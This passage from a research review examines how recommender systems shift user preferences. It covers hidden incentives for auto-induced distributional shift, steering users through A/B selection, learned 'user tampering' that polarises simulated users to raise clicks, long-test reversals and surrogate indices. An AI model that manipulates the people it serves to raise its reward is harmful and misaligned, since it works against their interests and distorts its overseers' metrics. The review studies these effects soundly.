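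Both models suggest that it matters how often a recommender tries something other than its best guess. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It models an algorithm that learns from the response to each recommendation and assumes that tastes are fixed, although in the model they drift towards whatever it recommends. Algorithms that experiment less can polarise users. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns users' preferences correctly, despite its false assumption, so a correct profile can describe preferences that the recommender helped to create.

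*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports evidence of a similar loop from a field experiment on a deployed system. The recommender learned from behaviour that a temporary campaign had prompted, and the change in engagement outlasted the campaign. A lasting change in the recommender can produce this result even if users' preferences stay the same.

### Selection between versions

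In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data "auto-induced distributional shift". The term covers changes in the audience and second-order changes in individuals.

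They separate several questions about an incentive that people often run together:

- An incentive is **present** if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is **revealed** if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is **hidden** if it is present but the learner would not pick it up in this way.
- The learner **pursues** it if it actually behaves that way.

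If some users are easier to predict than others, any recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive the difficult ones away. Myopic training can hide this incentive, because each training step compares predictions only on the current users. But the recommender can still drive users away by accident, and hiding the incentive gives it no reason to preserve users' tastes.

Krueger and colleagues built simple tests to find which training methods reveal such incentives. In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and training penalises the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each minimises the expected error at that step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected error now by about 0.25 but removes the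 first number's variance from the next step's error. Over many steps, this lowers the total error if that variance is greater than 0.25.

Ordinary training passed this test because each step moved the predictions towards whatever would have reduced the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. If one learner's second prediction rises above 0.5, its errors on the first number shrink, and it becomes more likely to be copied. Learners trained this way often failed the test, especially in large populations with frequent copying. The selection process had revealed a previously hidden incentive, even though the measure of success had not changed.

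In a second test, a learner chose whether to cooperate or defect at each step. If it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately and gained a full point at the next step. A learner that maximises only its current reward should therefore always defect. Under population-based training, learners often cooperated, even when the copying took place after every step and so had no longer a time horizon than the learners did. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, and is receiving the reward for that when the outer process measures its performance.

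Some learners failed this second test without any outer process. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, came to cooperate most of the time even though it gave no weight to future rewards. This happened only with a particular starting point, but it shows that setting the horizon to one step does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's sacrifice then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the sacrifice no longer improves the first learner's standing. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was small populations with very frequent copying, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

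Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article at the top of the page always increased that type of user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training kept copies of the recommenders that predicted clicks most accurately. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner than those trained without it, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically until only one type was left.

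Krueger and colleagues believe the remedy failed because the copies of the environment became too different. In the simple tests, all the copies worked in the same way, so any learner could be moved to any copy. In the news simulation, each copy soon had users with different interests, and behaviour that was good in one was not good in another. Swapping hampered ordinary learning and made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training. Removing the incentive to shift users' interests also could not prevent every shift in this simulation, because interests shift whenever the recommender shows anything.

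Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the simulation and that the experiment tests only whether selection increases it. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection was associated with more shift only when they were right more than 60% of the time. The pattern also required a roughly even mix of users at the start and an audience that changed faster than individual interests.

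Few companies run population-based training on live users, but they do choose between versions of a recommender with A/B tests. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, explain why this choice can have a similar effect. Let $R(\phi,\theta)$ be the error of a new model $\theta$ on data that users produce while the company is using an old model $\phi$. The new model's error once it is in use is then

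$$R(\theta,\theta) = R(\phi,\theta) + \big[R(\theta,\theta) - R(\phi,\theta)\big].$$

The first term on the right measures how well the new model fits existing behaviour, and improving it is ordinary learning. The term in brackets is the new model's effect on behaviour, and Hardt and colleagues call improving it steering. Training on past logs optimises only the first term. An A/B test measures the whole sum because people in the test group are using the new version, so choosing the winner can favour steering without anyone intending it. The same reasoning applies if the company counts clicks instead of errors.

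Hardt and colleagues prove that a company can gain only a limited amount by steering users if its power over them is small. They measure this power as the largest average change in people's data that the company could cause by changing its model. This includes people watching a video because it is now at the top of the page, so a platform can have great power in this sense without changing anyone's tastes.

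Selection by A/B test is becoming more automated. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes a system in use at YouTube, in which AI agents propose changes to the model that ranks videos on the watch page. A fast loop screens the proposals on past data, and a slow loop tests those that pass on live users against the company's main business metrics. On average, the agents' changes improved the YouTube-wide metric more than 64% of the changes launched manually in the previous six months did. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar systems and reports that the outer loop of Google's system judges candidates by delayed business metrics.

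In Krueger and colleagues' tests, hidden incentives showed up more often in larger populations of learners, so a company that tries more candidate recommenders may be more likely to find one that performs better by changing its users. Judging the candidates over a longer period would give such changes more time to improve their results. This is a reason to check whether YouTube has selected recommenders that change users, but it is not evidence that it has, because a candidate can also win by predicting better.

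### Long-horizon training

A long-horizon recommender can connect a change in the user with later clicks during its own training. Kasirzadeh and Evans represent this in a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The recommendation $A_t$ affects the recorded state $S_{t+1}$, which includes the user's clicks and determines the reward $R_t$. This is the path that designers intend. There is also a path through $\theta$, their variable for what the log leaves out:

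$$A_t \rightarrow \theta_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow R_{t+1}.$$

A recommendation along this path changes the person, who then clicks more. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes people to raise its later reward. They call tampering "learnable" if the recommender can influence $\theta$ and doing so would increase its expected reward. A recommender "exploits" it if its learned policy (its rule for what to recommend in each situation) differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

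They tested this in a simulation where a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
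| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance cannot exceed 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, but centrists do not react like this to either. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research that found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

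Suppose each opposing article raised the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by exactly 10%. A recommender that always showed her left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks from 30 recommendations. If it showed her seven right-wing articles first, it would get an average of only 0.7 clicks from those, but her chance of clicking on left-wing articles would then have reached the maximum, and the remaining 23 recommendations would yield about 17 more clicks. A myopic recommender with an accurate model of her tastes would never show her the first right-wing article, because she has a 10% chance of clicking on it, compared with 40% for a left-wing one.

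Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning, which provably finds the best policy in a problem of this type, and ran the trained policy 10,000 times for each user. For left-wing users, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing articles in roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, though they got few clicks, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The exception was the centrist user, who mostly saw articles that matched their existing tastes. The policy used the same strategy on four users who had not been part of its training.

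A much simpler policy earned a similar number of clicks. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced policies that tampered with users when a safer policy did about as well. But the comparison also suggests that deliberate polarisation earned few extra clicks, even in a simulation designed to make it possible. The simple policy also polarised users somewhat, since about a third of its random recommendations to left-wing and right-wing users came from the opposing side.

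The remedies researchers have proposed for AI systems that interfere with their own reward do not carry over easily to recommenders. A recommender can change its users while the reward function still counts their clicks correctly. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider rewarding the recommender for the clicks that an early model of the user would predict, so that later changes in her tastes would not increase its reward. But if she became interested in politics for her own reasons, the recommender would keep serving her old tastes.

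The simulation's relevance to real platforms depends partly on how far into the future their recommenders count rewards. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* reports that the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page uses reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can use a short or long horizon. If a recommender counts rewards only until the end of a session, for instance, a change in taste that leads to more clicks only next month adds nothing to its reward.

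### Do click maximisers learn to make people predictable?

A popular claim is that recommenders trained to maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable, often by pushing them towards extreme political views. Kasirzadeh and Evans trace this concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who links it to recommenders that use reinforcement learning. A recommender can learn to change people only if the results of the change influence what it does next, through either long-horizon training or selection between versions. A side effect of myopic training does not meet this condition.

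The claim also equates predictability with clicks. A reader who opens 1% of the stories she sees is highly predictable but gives a recommender few clicks. Suppose another reader opens 30% of stories about politics and 30% of stories about sport. If she comes to open 60% of political stories and no sport, a recommender that knows this can get twice as many clicks from her by showing her only politics. Her response to any one political story is slightly harder to predict than before, because 60% is closer to an even chance than 30%. The recommender gains clicks because she now has a strong taste that it can find and serve.

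Krueger and colleagues selected their recommenders for accurate prediction, so predictability was part of the goal in their simulation. Hardt and colleagues also take accuracy as the goal when they write that a firm could steer people "towards more predictable behavior". Companies that choose between versions by engagement or revenue select for those instead, and they may or may not correlate with predictability.

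The simulations therefore support only the claim that, if recommendations can change users in ways that increase clicks, some training methods will learn to do so. They don't show that real recommendations have such effects, because the researchers wrote the effects into the simulated users. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a more extreme user clicks more on her own side's articles and no less on anything else, so making users more extreme always increases clicks. Real effects may be smaller and vary more between people, and a recommender might have trouble distinguishing them from other causes of changes in clicks.

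People could become more predictable even if no recommender has learned to make them so. In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, the chance that a user likes an item moves towards 0 or 1, though nothing in the training favours this.

### What an evaluator could look for

A long-horizon recommender that tampered with users would give up some clicks to do so. An evaluator who can see the recommender's predictions could look for runs of items that it showed despite low predicted responses, followed by higher responses to something else. But the same pattern could come from a recommender that showed items only to learn a user's tastes, or from one that planned around which users would leave. The evaluator could train a second version with a one-step horizon and compare how the two affect similar groups of users. Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering by a stricter comparison, with a world where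 recommendations do not affect preferences, but that comparison is possible only in a simulation.

If selection between versions is responsible, the training of any one version may look normal, and the evidence would be in the company's record of A/B tests. Versions that won by changing people might show an advantage that grew during the test and partly remained after users returned to the old version. It would also help to compare the winners with rejected versions that predicted past clicks equally well, since a difference between them in live use must come from something the past data did not capture.

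Side effects of myopic training would continue even if the company stopped selecting versions by A/B test and kept the horizon at one step. They should depend on what the recommender shows and how quickly it adapts. Kalimeris and colleagues found in simulations that updating the profile more slowly reduced amplification. An evaluator could therefore randomly assign users to faster or slower updates, or to more or less varied recommendations, and see whether the groups' tastes diverge. The trend in clicks alone would be a poor guide to changes in taste, because clicks might rise if exposure strengthened a taste and fall if exposure weakened it.

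## When do short-term metrics mislead about the long run?

A recommender may change its users slowly, but platforms judge most updates to their recommenders within weeks. A few companies have kept some A/B tests running for months or years, so they can compare early results with later ones. The fullest account of these comparisons is the 2026 paper by Sigerson and colleagues, which combines published evidence with what participants in the industry workshop knew from their own work.

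An early result can be wrong about the size or the sign of a long-run effect. If the sign is wrong, a change that looks good after a week turns out to be bad after a year.

### What usually happens

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and some run more than 100,000. Sigerson and colleagues cite evidence from 13 organisations that most tests last two weeks or less. They count at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or longer.

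The size of an effect often changes during a long test. When Pinterest tested badges, the small markers that show there is something new in an app, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and this effect was still growing after four months.

According to the workshop participants, a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows exponentially towards its final size, a test would show about 15% of the final effect after one week and 28% after two.

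Most participants did not think reversals of sign were common. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report that they looked for a Microsoft test in which a statistically significant effect in one direction became significant in the other as users got used to a feature, and could not find one. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests.

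Kohavi and colleagues also explain why people who run tests often think they see a reversal coming. A test has little data in its first few days, so its estimate can start far from the truth and drift towards it as more data arrives. In one of their examples, a negative result climbed steadily for four days and looked as if it would soon turn positive. But both groups were using the same version of the service, so the true effect was zero.

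### Four reversals

Sigerson and colleagues identify three types of change for which reversals are more common. One is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Another is pricing on services such as Airbnb, where the interval between booking and stay can bias a short test. The third is a change in how much the ranking favours high-quality or relevant content, and this type matters most for recommenders that optimise clicks. The clearest cases involving quality or relevance are these:

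| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent users only the notifications it considered relevant | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook ranked posts for a random group with fewer penalties for low quality | After one month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, the group was less active than other users |
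| YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a holdout |
| Bing deliberately showed worse search results | For three days, users made more visits | After almost two weeks, they had made significantly fewer visits |

Bing's experiment shows most clearly how a reversal can happen. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day test in early 2011 in which Microsoft gave about half of 2.2 million users an older, worse ranking algorithm. On the first day, these users typed over 2% more distinct queries per session than the control group because they had to rephrase their searches. The share of queries that led to a page they stayed on for more than 30 seconds dropped at once. But the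 number of sessions per user, a measure of how often people come back, rose for three days before it began to fall.

Many people in the test never saw badly degraded results, because the top few were often the same in both groups. Song and colleagues therefore picked out about 450 queries for which the old algorithm's top three results were much worse. They followed about 5,000 people in each group who first typed one of these queries after the third week. After the treated users saw the bad results, their daily sessions fell by 5% within a few days and by as much as 20% later. They typed more queries than the control group for about a week, then fewer.

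Users who saw the bad results also began to use Bing for different things. Beforehand, about 40% of their queries were meant to reach a particular site, such as Facebook. That share reached 64% on day 40. Song and colleagues conclude that users first worked harder to complete the same tasks and then "gradually lost confidence". They suggested that these users might take their harder searches to another search engine, though they could not confirm this from Bing's logs.

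This is a second-order change, but probably in beliefs rather than preferences. Users presumably wanted good answers as much as before, but no longer expected Bing to provide them. The delay arose because they needed several bad experiences to revise that expectation, and until then each failed search produced extra activity.

The choice of metric can make such a delay look like a success. Kohavi and colleagues describe another Bing test in which a bug produced very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, since people had to search again and the adverts looked more useful next to bad results. The researchers break the number of queries in a month into three factors:

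$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so it cannot show whether a better service would attract more people. Queries per session can rise because people can't find what they want. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend judging a search engine mainly by sessions per user. The deliberate experiment shows that even this metric can move in the wrong direction for a few days.

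Sigerson and colleagues do not explain why Facebook's notification filter had its effect, but a similar process could account for it. Notifications prompt immediate visits, so sending fewer reduces visits at first. Over time, people may learn that the remaining notifications are worth opening. Suppose someone gets ten notifications a day and opens 20% of them, making two visits. If the filter leaves four and she still opens 20%, she makes 0.8 visits. If she later comes to trust them and opens 60%, she makes 2.4.

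Some of the lost notifications may also have been unnecessary. Meta (2022) notes in an engineering post about Instagram that many very active users would have come across the stories in their daily digest notification anyway. This could explain why a filter does little harm, but not why time spent would eventually rise above its old level.

The evidence on the other two cases is less direct, because *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) takes both from earlier accounts. The one-month figure for Facebook comes from an internal company document, and the two-year result comes from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The paper doesn't give the size of the later drop. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at the company, quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr.

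In the Facebook test, the company removed several "quality terms", which raise or lower an item's ranking score according to its quality. The largest effect came from removing the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. Clickbait attracts clicks at once but disappoints people afterwards, so a group that sees more of it could be more active at first and lose interest later. YouTube made the opposite change. People presumably watched less when tabloid-style videos became harder to find, and watched more again as they found other videos or came to expect better recommendations.

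Slow reactions by users could explain the Facebook result, but so could changes to the ranking during the test. Sigerson and colleagues warn that in many long tests one group's version keeps changing. If Facebook improved its quality terms during the two years, the difference in ranking between the groups would have been larger at the end than after one month. The later drop would still suggest that quality terms help to keep users active, but not that the original change took two years to reduce activity.

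### Why the quality of content matters so often

Readers decide whether to click before they read a story, so clicks reflect what they expected rather than what they got. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) compares ranking by engagement to selling apples only by how they look. People can mostly judge a joke or a picture by its appearance, but not a factual claim.

The reader of crime stories shows how the delay arises. She clicks when she expects a story to be worth more to her than the time it takes to read. Suppose a useful story is worth 5 to her, the time to read any story is worth 1, and she correctly believes that 30% of the stories are useful. She then gains 0.5 per click on average. If the recommender switches to stories with more enticing headlines, of which only 10% are useful, she loses 0.5 per click on average, but she will keep clicking until her estimate of the useful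 share falls below 20%. A test that ends before then will record at least as many clicks as before the switch.

Cunningham argues that the problem persists even after readers learn to distrust enticing headlines. In his model, half the publishers are honest and print only true headlines, while the other half print whatever attracts clicks. A headline with appeal $s$ is worth $s$ to the reader if it is true and nothing if it is false. Once readers have adjusted, every headline with an appeal below $\kappa$ is true, and above that level the share of true headlines is $\kappa/s$. If $\kappa = 2$, for instance, a third of the headlines with an appeal of 3 are false, as are half of those with an appeal of 4.

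Every headline above $\kappa$ therefore has the same expected value to the reader, since $s \times \kappa/s = \kappa$, and gets the same share of clicks. Clicks can no longer show which of these headlines are worth reading. A separate measure of quality, such as a fact-check, adds information that clicks lack, and in the model readers gain more if the ranking uses it alongside clicks. This may explain why quality signals help keep users even on services where people have long been wary of clickbait.

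Cunningham and colleagues report that many participants in an earlier workshop had found that items with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality. The participants considered the problem especially serious for political and health content. This relationship is hard to measure, though, because a feed that scores items on both engagement and quality rarely shows any that do badly on both. Among the items shown, the more engaging ones can therefore be of lower quality on average, even if engagement and quality are unrelated in the whole catalogue.

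### Are reversals rare, or rarely detected?

The workshop participants agreed that publications probably overstate how common reversals are, because a reversal is more interesting to report than a result that didn't change. Companies run tens of thousands of tests a year, but the same few examples keep appearing. Some suspected reversals are only the early noise that Kohavi and colleagues describe.

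There are also several reasons why companies might fail to detect reversals that do happen:

- Most tests are too short. Facebook's quality result changed sign at some point between one month and two years, so a comparison of two weeks with two months might have missed it.
- Teams stop tests that look bad. Kohavi and colleagues see little value in continuing a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. Facebook's notification filter and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos both looked harmful at first, so a team following this advice might have ended both tests before the results improved.
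- Running a test for longer does not always make it more precise. For most metrics, more data narrows the margin of error. Kohavi and colleagues found that for sessions per user it hardly narrows, because the differences between users' totals grow relative to the average as the days go by. To detect a small effect on how often people return, a company needs more users in the test as well as more time.
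- Short tests include too many of the most active users, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, and miss anyone who does not visit while the test is running. The people who visit least may react differently.

Teams end tests with very bad early results, so companies have more evidence about whether early gains last than about whether early losses do. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. The participants' view that reversals are rare therefore rests largely on experience with tests their companies chose to continue.

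Both readings may be partly right. Across all platform tests, a reversal within a few months is probably unusual. But a company that runs 10,000 tests a year would still see 100 reversals if only 1% of its tests reversed. An overall rate is also a poor guide to how often reversals happen among changes that raise clicks but lower quality, which are the changes a click-optimising recommender is most likely to make. Sigerson and colleagues cite no estimate of how often such changes reverse, or of how often any change reverses after several years.

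### Long-run engagement and long-run preference

These companies mostly measure long-run visits, watch time and revenue, so even a perfect record of long tests would not show whether users still want the same things. When early and late results agree, a company learns only that its short test was a good guide to later behaviour.

Suppose a news app introduces a new ranking, and visits rise by 3% in the first week because the ranking is better at finding stories readers already like. A year later, the app has used up its best stories of that type, and the original benefit is gone. But the ranking has also shown readers a lot of alarming news, and they have developed a taste for it that makes them visit 3% more often than the control group. The short test exactly predicted the long-run effect on visits, but by then the effect came entirely from a change in preferences.

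A disagreement between early and late results does not show that users' preferences changed. Bing's users came back less often because they expected less from the search engine. In the test with the Facebook quality terms, a fall in average activity could mean that everyone became slightly less active or that a few people left.

Reversals suggest that long tests can detect one kind of harm, in which people are disappointed and eventually stop coming. But people whose tastes change may not be disappointed. The reader who moved from science stories to crime may be satisfied with the app, and if she visits as often as before, a holdout that records only visits will not show the change, however long the test runs. Long tests can also miss harm to people whose tastes have not changed, such as the users in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, who gain less as hard-to-stop content lengthens their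 sessions.

Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait, from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. Platforms have often found that showing less clickbait keeps more users in the long run, but that showing less sensitive content loses users. A company that optimised perfectly for long-run visits would therefore have a reason to remove clickbait and keep much of the sensitive content.

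*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic content at random on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who saw less of it spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts. This doesn't show that toxic content had changed what anyone wanted, since some people may always have found it engaging. But if it had, a company that looked only at time spent and revenue would have had no reason to notice.

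Regular use is also weak evidence that a service is good for its users. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned some people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Their well-being improved, and they used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. People's use of Facebook therefore depended partly on their past use, through habit or perhaps because they had not known what life without it would be like. A holdout would have counted their earlier visits as a success.

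Attitudes can also change without a matching change in use. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that six months of alternative rankings reduced an index of political polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, while daily use fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

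## Can long-run effects be predicted from short-run measurements?

Because most A/B tests end before a change has had its full effect, companies try to predict the later effect from early data. The simplest way is to assume that the later effect on a metric will equal the early effect, or a fixed multiple of it. Sigerson and colleagues call this an autosurrogate, and the participants in their workshop said that more complex methods often do no better.

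An autosurrogate needs an early version of the outcome, which isn't always available. For example, a two-week test cannot record how many people use a service at least once a month. A more general method, the surrogate index, combines several short-term measurements into one prediction of a long-term outcome. It works only if those measurements capture everything about the new version that will matter later, and they can easily miss a slow change in what users want or believe.

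### How a surrogate index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets. The first comes from a new experiment, which has short-term measurements, called surrogates, for people on each version but has not run long enough to measure the long-term outcome. The second is an older dataset, not necessarily from an experiment, that contains both the same surrogates and the long-term outcome.

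Suppose a news app wants to know how a new ranking will affect the share of readers who are still active a year later. It would go through these steps:

1. Using last year's data, fit a model that predicts whether a reader was still active after a year from what she did in her first two weeks. Suppose each extra visit goes with a rise of 3 percentage points in her chance of staying, and each extra story she finishes goes with a rise of 1 point.
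2. Apply this model to every reader in both groups of the new test. The predicted chance of staying is the reader's surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the old ranking from the average for the new one. If the new ranking adds 0.2 visits and 0.5 finished stories per reader, the predicted effect is $3 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.1$ points.

In general, let $S$ be the surrogates, $Y$ the long-term outcome and $X$ what the company knew about a person beforehand. Let $W$ be 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and let $P$ show whether a person belongs to the experiment ($E$) or the older, observational data ($O$). The index is

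$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, X=x, P=O],$$

and in a randomised experiment the predicted effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=1, P=E] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=0, P=E].$$

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. A nine-year randomised trial in Riverside, one of the programme's sites, had found that the programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside most of the Riverside results, fitted an index on data from three other sites, and tried to predict the nine-year effect from the first few quarters.

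With six quarters of data, the index predicted an effect of 6.1 points. An autosurrogate estimate would have been far too high, because the effect averaged 11.7 points over those six quarters and later faded. But the index needed enough early data, since with only one quarter it predicted 1.1 points.

### What has to be true

The prediction equals the true long-term effect under three conditions. The first is that nothing affects both which version people get and how they turn out, apart from characteristics the researchers account for:

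$$W \perp \big(Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)\big) \mid X, P=E.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", the bar means "given", and $Y(1)$ is the outcome a person would have on the new version. A properly run A/B test meets this condition because it assigns versions at random.

The second condition is surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed for clinical trials in 1989:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X, P=E.$$

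In words, if two people started out alike and have the same short-term measurements (the surrogates), knowing which of them got the new version does not help predict their long-term outcomes. Any effect of the new version on those outcomes must show up in the surrogates.

Surrogacy can fail because the new version affects the outcome in a way the surrogates miss. It can also fail because of confounding, where something unmeasured affects both the surrogates and the outcome. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of confounding in which $S = W + U$ and $Y = S + U$. Here $U$ might be a person's free time, which makes them use the service more now and also makes them more likely to be using it next year.

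Among people on the old version, $W = 0$, so $S = U$ and $Y = 2U$. Each extra unit of early use goes with two extra units of the outcome. The new version raises early use by one unit, so an index fitted to data from the old version predicts a gain of two. The true gain is one, because the new version does not give anyone more free time. The index overestimates the effect even though the new version affects the outcome only through $S$.

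The third condition, comparability, concerns the older data:

$$P \perp Y \mid S, X.$$

The relationship between early behaviour and the later outcome must be the same in the older data as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues illustrate this with advertising. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy. A click on a clickbait advert doesn't indicate much interest in the product, so an index based on past clicks would predict too many purchases. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the error, since people tricked into clicking tend not to stay.

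A company with only these two datasets cannot check surrogacy or comparability, because neither dataset records both which version each user had and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in the two datasets could contradict these conditions. They could check surrogacy in the Riverside trial only because it also recorded the long-term outcome. When the surrogates covered nine months or less, surrogacy clearly failed, since knowing who had been in the programme still helped to predict later employment.

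### The surrogate paradox

An index can predict a gain when the truth is a loss. Suppose a reader's chance of still using the news app after a year, in percent, is

$$Y = 30 + 2 \times \text{clicks} + 5 \times \text{trust},$$

where clicks are her daily average and trust is her confidence, from 0 to 10, that the app's headlines lead to something worth reading. Clicks really do help to keep her, perhaps because reading becomes part of her day. The app records clicks but not trust.

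Under the old ranking, the average reader makes 5 clicks a day and has a trust score of 6, so her chance of staying is $30 + 10 + 30 = 70\%$. A new ranking favours more enticing headlines. Her clicks rise to 6 and her trust score falls to 5, so her chance of staying is now $30 + 12 + 25 = 67\%$.

If clicks and trust were unrelated in past data, the index correctly assigns 2 points to each extra daily click. It predicts that the new ranking will raise retention from 70% to 72%, but retention will actually fall to 67%. The error is larger if readers with more trust also clicked more in the past. For example, if each extra click went with 0.4 points more trust, the index assigns $2 + 5 \times 0.4 = 4$ points to each click and predicts 74%.

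Surrogacy fails in this example because clicks no longer give the app all the information it needs to predict whether a reader will stay. A reader with average trust who makes 6 clicks a day has a 72% chance of staying under the old ranking, but only a 67% chance under the new one. The new ranking has changed what readers believe the stories will offer, a second-order change that the app does not measure, so the index gets the sign of the effect wrong.

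Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines it as a case in which the treatment raises the surrogate on average and the surrogate raises the outcome on average, but the treatment lowers the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the best-known case, a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms, which were associated with deaths from heart disease. Regulators approved the drug on that basis, and later trials found that it increased those deaths.

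*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate? The loss of trust is a case of this.
- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together only because of confounding?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate matters to the outcome in others?

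The last problem can arise even if clicks are the only thing that changes. Suppose that for half of the readers, each extra daily click raises the chance of staying by 4 percentage points, and for the other half clicks make no difference. The average effect is 2 points per click. A new ranking reduces the first half's clicks by one a day and increases the second half's by two. Average clicks rise by 0.5, so an index that uses the average effect predicts a gain of 1 point. In fact, the chance of staying falls by 4 points for the first half and doesn't change for the second, so it falls by 2 points overall.

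*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with higher surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, and people with the same surrogate value must have better outcomes with the treatment than without it. A ranking that reduces readers' trust can meet the first two conditions but fail the third. The company cannot check the third without long-term data.

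### How well have predictions worked?

The 95% agreement between early and later decisions at Netflix, mentioned above, comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which tested such predictions on 1,098 test arms, meaning new versions that Netflix had compared with an existing one. All were changes to the algorithms that personalise the service. For each arm, the researchers predicted the average daily outcome over 63 days from its daily values in the first 14, then compared the prediction with the effect Netflix had measured over the full 63 days.

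The index never recommended launching a version that the full 63-day data showed to be significantly harmful. But 95% agreement with those data was easier to reach than it sounds, because 79% of the arms had no statistically significant effect over the full period. The full data supported 79% of the launches the index recommended, and the index identified 65% of all the launches those data supported. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that the full data supported launching only about one arm in ten, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the data about 90% of the time.

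Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good versions may be acceptable, because shorter tests free up users for more tests. By their estimate, 53% more two-week tests would make up for the lost launches, and a company that cut its tests from two months to two weeks could run up to four times as many.

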